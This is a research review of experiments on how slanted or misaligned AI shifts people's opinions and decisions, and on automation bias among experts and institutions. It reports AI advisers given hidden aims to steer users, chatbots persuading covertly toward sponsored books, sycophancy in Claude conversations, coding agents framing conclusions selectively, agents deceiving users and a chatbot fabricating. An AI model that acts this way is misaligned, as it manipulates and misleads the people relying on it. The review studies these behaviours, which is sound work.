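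The tissue task was also unusually easy. People working alone got about 95 per cent of even the hardest images right, so an AI with 83 per cent accuracy could hardly help them. Organisations have more reason to use AI where it is faster or more accurate than their staff. In those cases, people might copy more of its errors because the errors are harder to spot, but they would also gain more from its correct answers.

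None of these experiments tested people again after days or weeks, so the evidence on persistence covers only minutes. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but they described no delay between the part with the AI and the part without it. In their 2026 experiment, which used the same kind of task, the whole session took about 13 minutes.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin and mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a case study in which Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. Although the study concerns real work, a case study can't easily rule out other reasons for the change.

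*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), however, provides weak evidence against copying. It compares the errors that language models and human forecasters make on different categories of question. The correlation between the two error patterns fell from 0.87 to −0.28 after ChatGPT appeared, but it should have risen if forecasters had been absorbing the models' errors. The evidence is weak because the mix of questions may have changed over the same period.

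Whether a learned error lasts probably depends on what people find out afterwards. Vicente and Matute describe no feedback after the practice images, so participants had little chance to discover that their new rule was wrong. A doctor who later sees biopsy results could unlearn a skewed rule, but a recruiter who never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed might keep one for years.

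## How can a language model shift opinions and choices without saying anything false?

A language model can influence people using only true statements, whereas the AI in Vicente and Matute's diagnosis task gave some wrong labels that a careful participant could spot. A model's answer has room for only part of what is known about a subject, so it depends on choices about what to include, how to word it and what to put first. If those choices consistently favour one side, readers may come to favour it too. Researchers have measured such effects on political opinions, purchases and personal decisions. The largest shifts came from models researchers had told to push people in one direction.

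### Five ways to slant a true account

Suppose a town closes its main street to cars for a year, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the closure should become permanent.

Selection means choosing which facts to report. Sales rose in six shops and fell in six, but the answer describes three that gained and one that lost. Omission leaves out a fact that would change the meaning of another. The answer mentions that pollution on the main street fell by a fifth, but not that it rose on the next street, where the traffic went. Framing puts the same fact in more or less favourable words. If 55 per cent of residents supported the closure, "most residents supported it" and "almost half did not support it" are both true.

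Many people read only the beginning of an answer, so if the benefits come first, they may never reach the drawbacks. Software can also suggest wording that the user adopts as her own. When the resident writes to the council and types "The closure would", an autocomplete tool suggests "make the street safer for children". She agrees and accepts it, and her letter now makes an argument she might not have thought of.

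Selection alone can have a large effect. Suppose the resident starts out thinking the closure is equally likely to help or hurt trade. Reading about a shop that gained multiplies her odds that it helps by 1.5, and reading about one that lost divides them by 1.5. If she read about all 12 shops, the effects would cancel and she would stay at 50 per cent. After reading about three gains and one loss, her odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 / 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69 per cent. Everything she read was true, but she mistook the four shops for a fair sample of the twelve, and she could check all four without discovering that mistake.

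### Suggested wording

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment on writing assistants, led by Maurice Jakesch. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that favoured one answer. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

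*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to political questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026. Participants wrote about a social issue while an AI tool suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

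In a survey after the writing task, participants' opinions were closer to the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. An average shift of that size could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in four moved two points and the rest didn't move.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments that participants simply read, so exposure to the arguments can't fully explain the effect. The researchers think that people were persuaded partly by their own writing, since psychologists have found that expressing a view can change what a person believes. But that can't fully explain it either, because opinions moved even among participants who did not accept the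 suggested text. Perhaps a suggestion that appears mid-sentence affects which argument the writer considers next, whether or not she uses the words.

Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased, and most found them reasonable. The researchers warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning prevented the shift. The suggestions affected people of all political leanings.

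These experiments show what a tool can do when researchers deliberately make it one-sided. They do not establish that the autocomplete in ordinary email has this effect, since an everyday product might suggest arguments for both sides or avoid the subject.

### A slant that nobody requested

Shu and colleagues' experiment on historical summaries comes closer to everyday use, because some participants read text that GPT-4o wrote without any political instruction. The model's only role was "historian and teacher". For the summaries with a requested slant, the researchers gave the model a set of liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. These were participants' average opinions afterwards, on the five-point scale where higher scores are more liberal:

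| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The latent slant, which came from training, had about half the effect of the requested liberal slant and was about as strong as the requested conservative one. All three effects were small. The difference of 0.10 between readers of the default summaries and Wikipedia readers is 0.14 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the texts had the same effect. For the liberal framing, the figure is 58 per cent.

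The effect of the latent slant is also less certain. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries made no significant difference in any group. A small effect is easy to miss in a smaller group, but a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that each group showed no effect, which is hard to reconcile with an effect on participants as a whole. The liberal framing, by contrast, moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points.

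The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the liberal instructions may have matched a lean the model already had, while the conservative ones worked against it. They also found that GPT-4o tended to frame other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, in a liberal way by default, and that it still did so with simpler instructions. This is better evidence of a consistent slant in the text than of its effect on readers.

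AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a release about the study, calls the effects modest but warns that they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Each participant read only two summaries, so the experiment could not show whether the effects compound.

Framing may matter more when people are deciding what to buy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The researchers attribute this to the summaries' positive framing. The summaries are also shorter than the reviews, which might itself make a product more appealing.

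### Advice with a hidden aim

A company could also instruct a model to favour the company's interests over the user's. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such a model. Each of the 233 participants made three imaginary decisions, either financial ones, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to respond to a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

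Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, and then rated them again. One adviser tried to help the user. Another had a hidden aim of promoting one of the worse options, and a third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics. These are the shares of decisions in which people changed their preference, according to the results in the 2025 preprint:

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
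|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The influence tactics made no clear difference to these rates. The hidden aim was enough.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study under a new title in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that, in this version, the misaligned advisers raised participants' odds of preferring the worse option by about five to eight times. Some news coverage confused odds with frequency. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users*, for example, reported that participants chose unfavourable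 options "about five to eight times more often".

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Suppose that 20 per cent of people prefer a bad option with a neutral adviser and 58 per cent prefer it with a misaligned one. The odds rise from 20/80 to 58/42, which is 5.5 times as high, but people prefer the bad option only 2.9 times as often. The largest shift in the published financial results was also 38 points, and the largest for emotional decisions was 20 points.

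The switching rates in the preprint also imply smaller multiples. When the AI had a hidden aim, people switched to a worse option 2.2 times as often in the financial decisions and 3.3 times as often in the emotional ones. The preprint's abstract gives different rates for the financial decisions (62.3 against 35.8 per cent), which would lower the 2.2 to 1.7.

These effects are still large, but they are hard to interpret. Every group had an adviser, so the comparison combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The neutral adviser moved many people to the best option, and participants with a misaligned adviser missed that benefit even if they did not follow its advice. The advisers also were not always truthful. One of the worse financial options was a product that did not exist, and the adviser with extra tactics sometimes made up information. The decisions were hypothetical,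 so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

Most people called the misaligned advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 87 per cent said this of the adviser that had only a hidden aim and 79 per cent of the one that also used tactics, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, but 13 per cent of people whose adviser had only a hidden aim mentioned them, as did 29 per cent of those whose adviser also used tactics. The tactics seem to have made people more suspicious without making the advice more persuasive.

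A larger study at Google, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence on influence without deception. In its experiments on public policy, finance and health, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. Afterwards they could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus.

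The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave another a hidden goal but told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its responses and the second in 8.8 per cent, but that the second still shifted some people's beliefs. Across the study, using these tactics more often was not reliably associated with greater influence, which agrees with Sabour and colleagues' result.

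The influence was strongest in finance and weakest in health, where the model's safety training may have made its answers more cautious and repetitive. Indian participants also responded differently from British and American ones, so the size of the effect in one country may be a poor predictor of its size in another.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a Kindle book to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot built on one of five leading language models.

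Afterwards, participants could say whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of their answers that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
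| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Participants picked one nearly three times as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page, and most of that increase came from the instruction to persuade rather than the conversational format. A chatbot that only showed the sponsored books first, with their original descriptions, did not do significantly better than the search page.

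Comparing the two chatbots without labels gives an estimate of how many choices the persuasion changed. When the chatbot did no more than show sponsored books first, 73.2 per cent of participants chose an unsponsored book. Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points. If it put nobody off a sponsored book, it redirected nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one (34.4 of every 73.2). For the chatbot that hid its intentions, the figure is about a fifth, so concealment made the persuasion much less effective as well as harder to notice.

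Most participants in the persuasion groups did not notice any bias. Only 22 per cent of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

Whether the persuasion did any harm is less clear. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and a similar share of every group (30 to 39 per cent) kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Sellers with poor products have more reason to pay for promotion, so sponsored choices in a real shop might be worse.

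Most of the participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, which suggests that they did not care much about the choice, and weak preferences are easy to shift. People may be harder to steer when choosing a car or a surgeon. However, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, professional analysts in an Anthropic experiment still chose the option their AI agent favoured 86 per cent of the time.

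### What happens in ordinary conversations

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people would discuss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They used Claude models to rate each conversation so no researcher had to read private messages.

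The researchers rated conversations for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. A conversation counted as moderate if Claude supported a questionable belief or gave biased information, and as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076 per cent) were severe. The researchers also rated whether users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude, and severe cases of these were even rarer.

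The risk was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate for one of these three kinds of risk, as were about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for around 40 per cent of all use.

The most common cause of reality distortion potential was sycophancy, in which the model agrees with whatever the user already believes. A sycophantic model could tell one person that her colleagues are plotting against her and tell one of those colleagues that she is plotting against him. Unlike the latent slant in GPT-4o's historical summaries, these errors favour each user's own view, so they might cancel out in an average over all users. A test for one overall political lean would then miss them.

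A high rating does not mean that anyone was harmed. Sharma and colleagues make a comparison with doctors, who have great influence over what their patients believe but usually use it well. The researchers could see only the conversation, so they usually could not tell what the user believed before it or did afterwards.

Some conversations contained signs of actual distortion. In 0.048 per cent of all the conversations studied, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had supported. In 0.018 per cent, the user seemed to have taken an action that did not fit their own values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and later regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the chatbot to report it.

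The figures could also be too high. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of the test cases, but there were only four levels, so a rating could be wrong and still count as close. Severe cases are rare, so even a few errors could inflate their number. If the system wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the cases it rated severe. There was also no comparison group, and someone who believes that his neighbours are spying on him might have found support for the idea elsewhere.

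Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, but the result is plausible because most people enjoy agreement. Developers often train models on users' preferences, so they could unintentionally reward sycophancy.

In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Possible causes include changes in Claude, in who submitted ratings, and in how much those people trusted Claude.

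### Neutral compared with what?

To measure a slant, researchers need a text to compare against, and in politics that text may be slanted too. The gap between readers of GPT-4o's default summaries and readers of Wikipedia would also appear if GPT-4o were perfectly balanced and Wikipedia leaned conservative. Every participant read some version of the events, so the experiment cannot measure how much Wikipedia itself moved opinions. The middle of the scale cannot serve as a neutral baseline either, because a score of 3 measures whether a person's views are moderate, not whether the text was fair.

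Another baseline could be the midpoint between the average opinions after the liberal and conservative framings, which is about 3.52. The average opinion was about 0.05 points above this midpoint among readers of the default summaries and about 0.05 points below it among Wikipedia readers. By that standard, GPT-4o and Wikipedia lean by similar amounts in opposite directions. But this assumes that the two requested slants were equally strong, which is doubtful if the conservative instructions worked against the model's existing lean.

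Giving each side equal space, a common idea of neutrality, misleads readers when the evidence is one-sided. An article would do this if it gave the claim that vaccines cause autism as much room as the research against it. A text could instead give each claim as much weight as the evidence supports. This works for whether the street closure helped shops, since sales rose in half of them and fell in the other half. Evidence alone can't settle whether safer streets are worth a longer drive, because that depends on what people value.

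Researchers can also ask readers from both sides whether a text is fair. It is reassuring if both sides say it is, but a text can satisfy everyone by leaving out whatever either side would dislike.

Researchers could also test for consistency, which doesn't require a neutral text for comparison. If a model calls a left-wing protest a "demonstration" and a very similar right-wing protest "unrest", it is treating them differently. Real events are never exactly alike, so researchers would have to invent matching pairs. The test would also miss a slant that applied to both sides, such as a tendency to make all protests sound dangerous.

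Experiments can avoid part of the problem by comparing opposite slants. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which people discussed political topics with a liberal, a conservative or a "neutral" model, without knowing which one they had. The topics were little known so that people would start with few opinions about them. If the liberal and conservative models leave people with different opinions, the slant has had an effect, whatever the correct opinion is. Comparisons with the neutral model are less reliable, because a model with no political instructions can still have a hidden slant.

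Researchers studying choices can sometimes build a baseline into the experiment. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so they knew how often people would choose sponsored books by chance. Sabour and colleagues wrote the options and made one better than the rest, so they could also identify a bad choice. Experiments on political opinions can show that two texts lead people to different views, but deciding which group is worse off requires a political judgement.

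## Does expertise protect people from a skewed AI?

Few participants in the experiments on autocomplete, summaries and sponsored books had special knowledge of the subject. Experiments with data analysts, radiologists and hospital clinicians suggest that expertise gives some protection, but often not much, even though an expert can compare the AI's answer with her own and may know which alternatives it left out.

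### Analysts and a coin toss

On 27 October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published the experiment in which professional analysts chose their AI agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, the researchers recruited 61 people experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, and the other 11 chose to work without an AI agent.

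The analysts evaluated an advisory programme for an imaginary farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand it. They made four choices, each between two reasonable options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of measuring productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin toss decided which option the AI agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The researchers told the agents to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it.

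Obozrevatel gives the figures for each choice:

| Choice | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| Which comparison method to use | 82% |
| Which farms to include | 81% |

Without any influence, about half the choices would have matched the coin toss. If the agents put nobody off an option, they changed 36 of every 100 choices, or nearly three-quarters of the 50 that would not otherwise have matched.

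Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Because of the coin toss, the agent should have disagreed with about half of these preferences, so about 77 per cent of these analysts' final choices would have matched the agent's (the average of the 60 per cent that switched to its choice and the 94 per cent that stayed with it). The rate for all choices was 86 per cent, so analysts who had not stated a preference must have followed the agent more than 86 per cent of the time. Forming a view first may therefore give some protection, although the analysts who stated a view may just have been the ones who felt strongly.

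Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. About half (52 per cent) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who gave it more credit, so their sense of independence was a poor guide to its actual influence on them.

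The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended this, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured something else. By that stage the analysts had numerical results to compare with a target productivity gain of 3 to 4 per cent. The earlier choices could still have affected those results.

With so few people, the difference of 18 percentage points has a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, reports a test on the full range of recommendations, which also included prolonging the programme. The p-value was 0.037 in a simple comparison and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics, so only the first was below the usual limit of 0.05. Both tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an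 effect only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, and neither result would be significant.

The agents also seem to have been useful. Three of the 50 analysts who used one made a serious methodological error, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. The difference in errors is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI and were less experienced on average, so they might have made more errors and taken longer than the others even if they had used an agent.

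Herdağdelen and colleagues made the agents' preferences strong so they could measure the effect. The influence may well be smaller in everyday work.

### Is it a mistake to accept a good argument?

TecnoAndroid points out that people can follow a convincing, methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. This seems right for any single choice. Both options were defensible, as in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, so an analyst who took the agent's side made no error. Most people also consider it reasonable to change one's mind when a colleague makes a good point.

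However, these analysts mostly heard a case for one side. If an agent can argue equally well for either option, its arguments are little evidence of which is better. Had an analyst's coin landed the other way, she would probably have found the opposite argument just as convincing. She could have discovered this by asking the agent for the best case against its suggestion.

Small preferences can also add up. Suppose the estimated productivity gain starts at 3.5 per cent, each of the four choices moves it up or down by 0.3 points, and the cooperative will expand the programme only if the estimate reaches 4 per cent. The analysts all have the same data, and every option is defensible. To recommend expansion, an analyst must choose the upward option at least three times. If analysts choose at random, 31 per cent of them will recommend expansion. If they all use an agent that always favours the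 upward option, and they follow it in 86 per cent of choices, 90 per cent will. If the agent always favours the downward option instead, 1 per cent will.

The final recommendation may also have moved so little in the experiment because the agent's preferences often pushed the estimate in different directions. If a separate coin toss set each of the four preferences, they would all have pushed the same way for only about one analyst in eight, and would have partly cancelled out for the rest. A commercial model might have the same preferences for every user. They would then not cancel out from one analyst to the next, and separate teams could agree without having reached their conclusions independently. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that such preferences could influence policy and research even though nobody chose them.

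Coding agents seem to have some preferences of this kind. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes a university class that used Claude Code to build a "council" of models from five companies, in which one model, the chairman, writes the final answer. Claude Code always made Claude the chairman. *Value leakage* reports that Claude models favoured Anthropic in other tasks, including one about a job offer.

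It is less clear that agents share a preferred way of analysing data. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as teams of human analysts, and Claude Code used a wider one. The agents' written conclusions were easier to influence than their estimates. When told to select findings that supported a hypothesis, Claude Code hardly changed its estimates, but it almost always presented the evidence as supportive in its conclusions. An expert who checked the estimates would have been much less likely to be misled than one who read only the conclusion.

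Checking each method may not be enough, though. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5 per cent of one set of analyses methodologically sound, yet agents often reported statistically significant effects in data where all the effects were zero. Sound analyses can still mislead when an agent chooses which one to report by its result. Models differed in this, and Claude explicitly refused to pick the most striking result, but according to the paper, this does not prove Claude models immune to such selection.

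### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Herdağdelen and colleagues did not test beginners, so their experiment cannot show whether the analysts' experience protected them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared less and more experienced radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

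| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

Long experience helped, but a few years made little difference. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. However, there were only five radiologists in the very experienced group, and they were still wrong more than half the time.

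When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups did about equally well. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy only on such cases might conclude that experience no longer mattered, and would learn otherwise only when the AI was wrong.

The table compares the radiologists' results with good and bad advice, so it does not show how well they would have done alone. If the images with wrong suggestions were harder to read, some of the errors would have occurred anyway. But harder images can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since all the groups saw the same images.

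In an older study, detection software hurt the performance of the most skilled mammogram readers. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software, a fall of about 15 percentage points according to the original paper (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013). The other 44 detected slightly more of the easier cancers, a gain of less than two points.

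One possible explanation is that skilled readers search less carefully where the software has marked nothing, which would be an error of omission. Less skilled readers would have missed the difficult cancers anyway, so searching less carefully would affect their results less. But this result depends on six people and 15 difficult cancers, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

### A consistent bias in hospital diagnosis

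The wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested a consistent skew. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it.

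Participants saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and from a model that the researchers had deliberately skewed for others. One skewed model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and another gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with obesity. Half the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly led to the prediction.

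Without AI, participants' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. The AI changed this by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Skewed model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations should have helped experts notice the skew, because the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis. They may have helped a little, but the difference of about two points was not statistically significant. Although these clinicians were trained to read chest X-rays, the skewed model lowered their accuracy much more than the ordinary model raised it.

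A model that is skewed for only some patients could still be worth using. Suppose that clinicians see no explanations, and that the model raises their accuracy by 2.9 points for most patients, as the ordinary model did, but lowers it by 11.3 points for the rest, as the skewed one did. Average accuracy would fall only if the skew affected more than about one patient in five (2.9 divided by the sum of 2.9 and 11.3). This threshold is rough because the 2.9-point estimate is uncertain. Even below it, the patients for whom accuracy fell would all belong to the same group. If the skew affected only patients over 80, and they made up one patient in ten, average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points while accuracy for those patients fell by about 11.

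Jabbour and colleagues used written cases in an online survey. In a hospital, clinicians might catch more errors because they could order another test or examine the patient again, but they would also have less time.

### Doctors who use a chatbot

A language model can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose, which might make its errors harder to reject than those of a tool that only highlights an X-ray. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They all diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

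Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The training did not fully protect the doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The errors were also individual mistakes rather than a skew.

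Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases using the usual reference sources, and half of them also had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

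Both trials used models that are no longer the best available. A newer model probably makes fewer errors, so its advice would be more worth following, but doctors would also see fewer mistakes that would make them wary.

### When experience helps

Logg and colleagues found in some experiments that people preferred advice from an algorithm. In another, they tested professionals who make forecasts in US national security. These experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and their answers were less accurate as a result. If the advice had been skewed, the experts would have absorbed less of the skew, but only because they discounted all the advice, good and bad, and experts gain more from being able to tell which advice to reject.

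To resist a skewed AI, an expert needs a judgement of her own to compare with the AI's. The analysts who had already stated a preference were less likely to end up with the agent's option, even though most switched when it disagreed. A radiologist who has practised for 15 years probably forms an impression of an image very quickly, which may be why the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. Such an impression is less useful when two options are equally defensible, because the expert has no reason to think her first choice was better.

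Fast and reliable feedback also helps. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic published in June 2026, people who knew more about their field more often accomplished what they set out to do and recovered from errors more easily. The gap between experts and people with intermediate knowledge was modest. A session counted as successful only if there was evidence, such as code that passed its tests, so many mistakes would have shown up within minutes. Few such tests exist for a choice between harvest per hectare and harvest per unit of cost.

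Long experience without clear feedback may only make people more confident. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices influenced the valuations of the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as those of students. The students admitted the influence, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property and their own judgement. Estate agents eventually learn what a house sells for, but the asking price may have influenced the buyer too, so the sale does not clearly show that their valuation was wrong.

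Expertise may even be a disadvantage when an AI agent deceives its user. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed such deception, and that in some scenarios experts in the field were more susceptible than other people. Perhaps an expert who recognises most of what an agent writes is less inclined to check the rest.

Experts could also lose some of their skill if they use AI every day. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the software and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so changes in patients or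 workload could explain part of the fall. If the AI did cause it, doctors who use the software may gradually lose the independent judgement they need to notice its mistakes.

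## What has happened when institutions acted on flawed outputs without questioning them?

The radiologists and analysts in these experiments could look at the image or data themselves. An official making a decision in a large organisation may see only a file containing a computer's output, with no record of how the computer produced it. Official inquiries, court rulings and one well-known paper describe four cases in which organisations acted on wrong or misleading outputs. Two involved AI and the other two ordinary software.

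| Case | System | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score | AI: a model that predicts patients' costs | Skew from a proxy label |
| Robodebt, Australia | Ordinary software: data matching and division | Skew against people with irregular earnings |
| Post Office Horizon, UK | Ordinary accounting software | Accounting errors that the Post Office treated as theft |
| West Midlands Police, UK | AI: Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot | Fabrication |

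### From an output to an official decision

The cases follow a similar path. A system produces a number or a statement, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. For example, an agency might demand money from everyone whose calculated debt is above zero. The result goes into a case file, usually without any note of how uncertain it is. An official acts on the file, and the person affected has to prove the result wrong, if she learns of it at all. Predictive policing can work this way. Laws that require human oversight are meant to interrupt the process by adding a reviewer.

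Putting the burden of proof on the person affected also hides the system's errors. Suppose an agency sends demands to 100,000 people, and 10,000 of them owe nothing. If 2,000 of those 10,000 appeal and win, and nobody else does, the agency can report an error rate of 2 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. Making it harder to appeal would lower the reported rate further, because fewer wrong demands would be cancelled.

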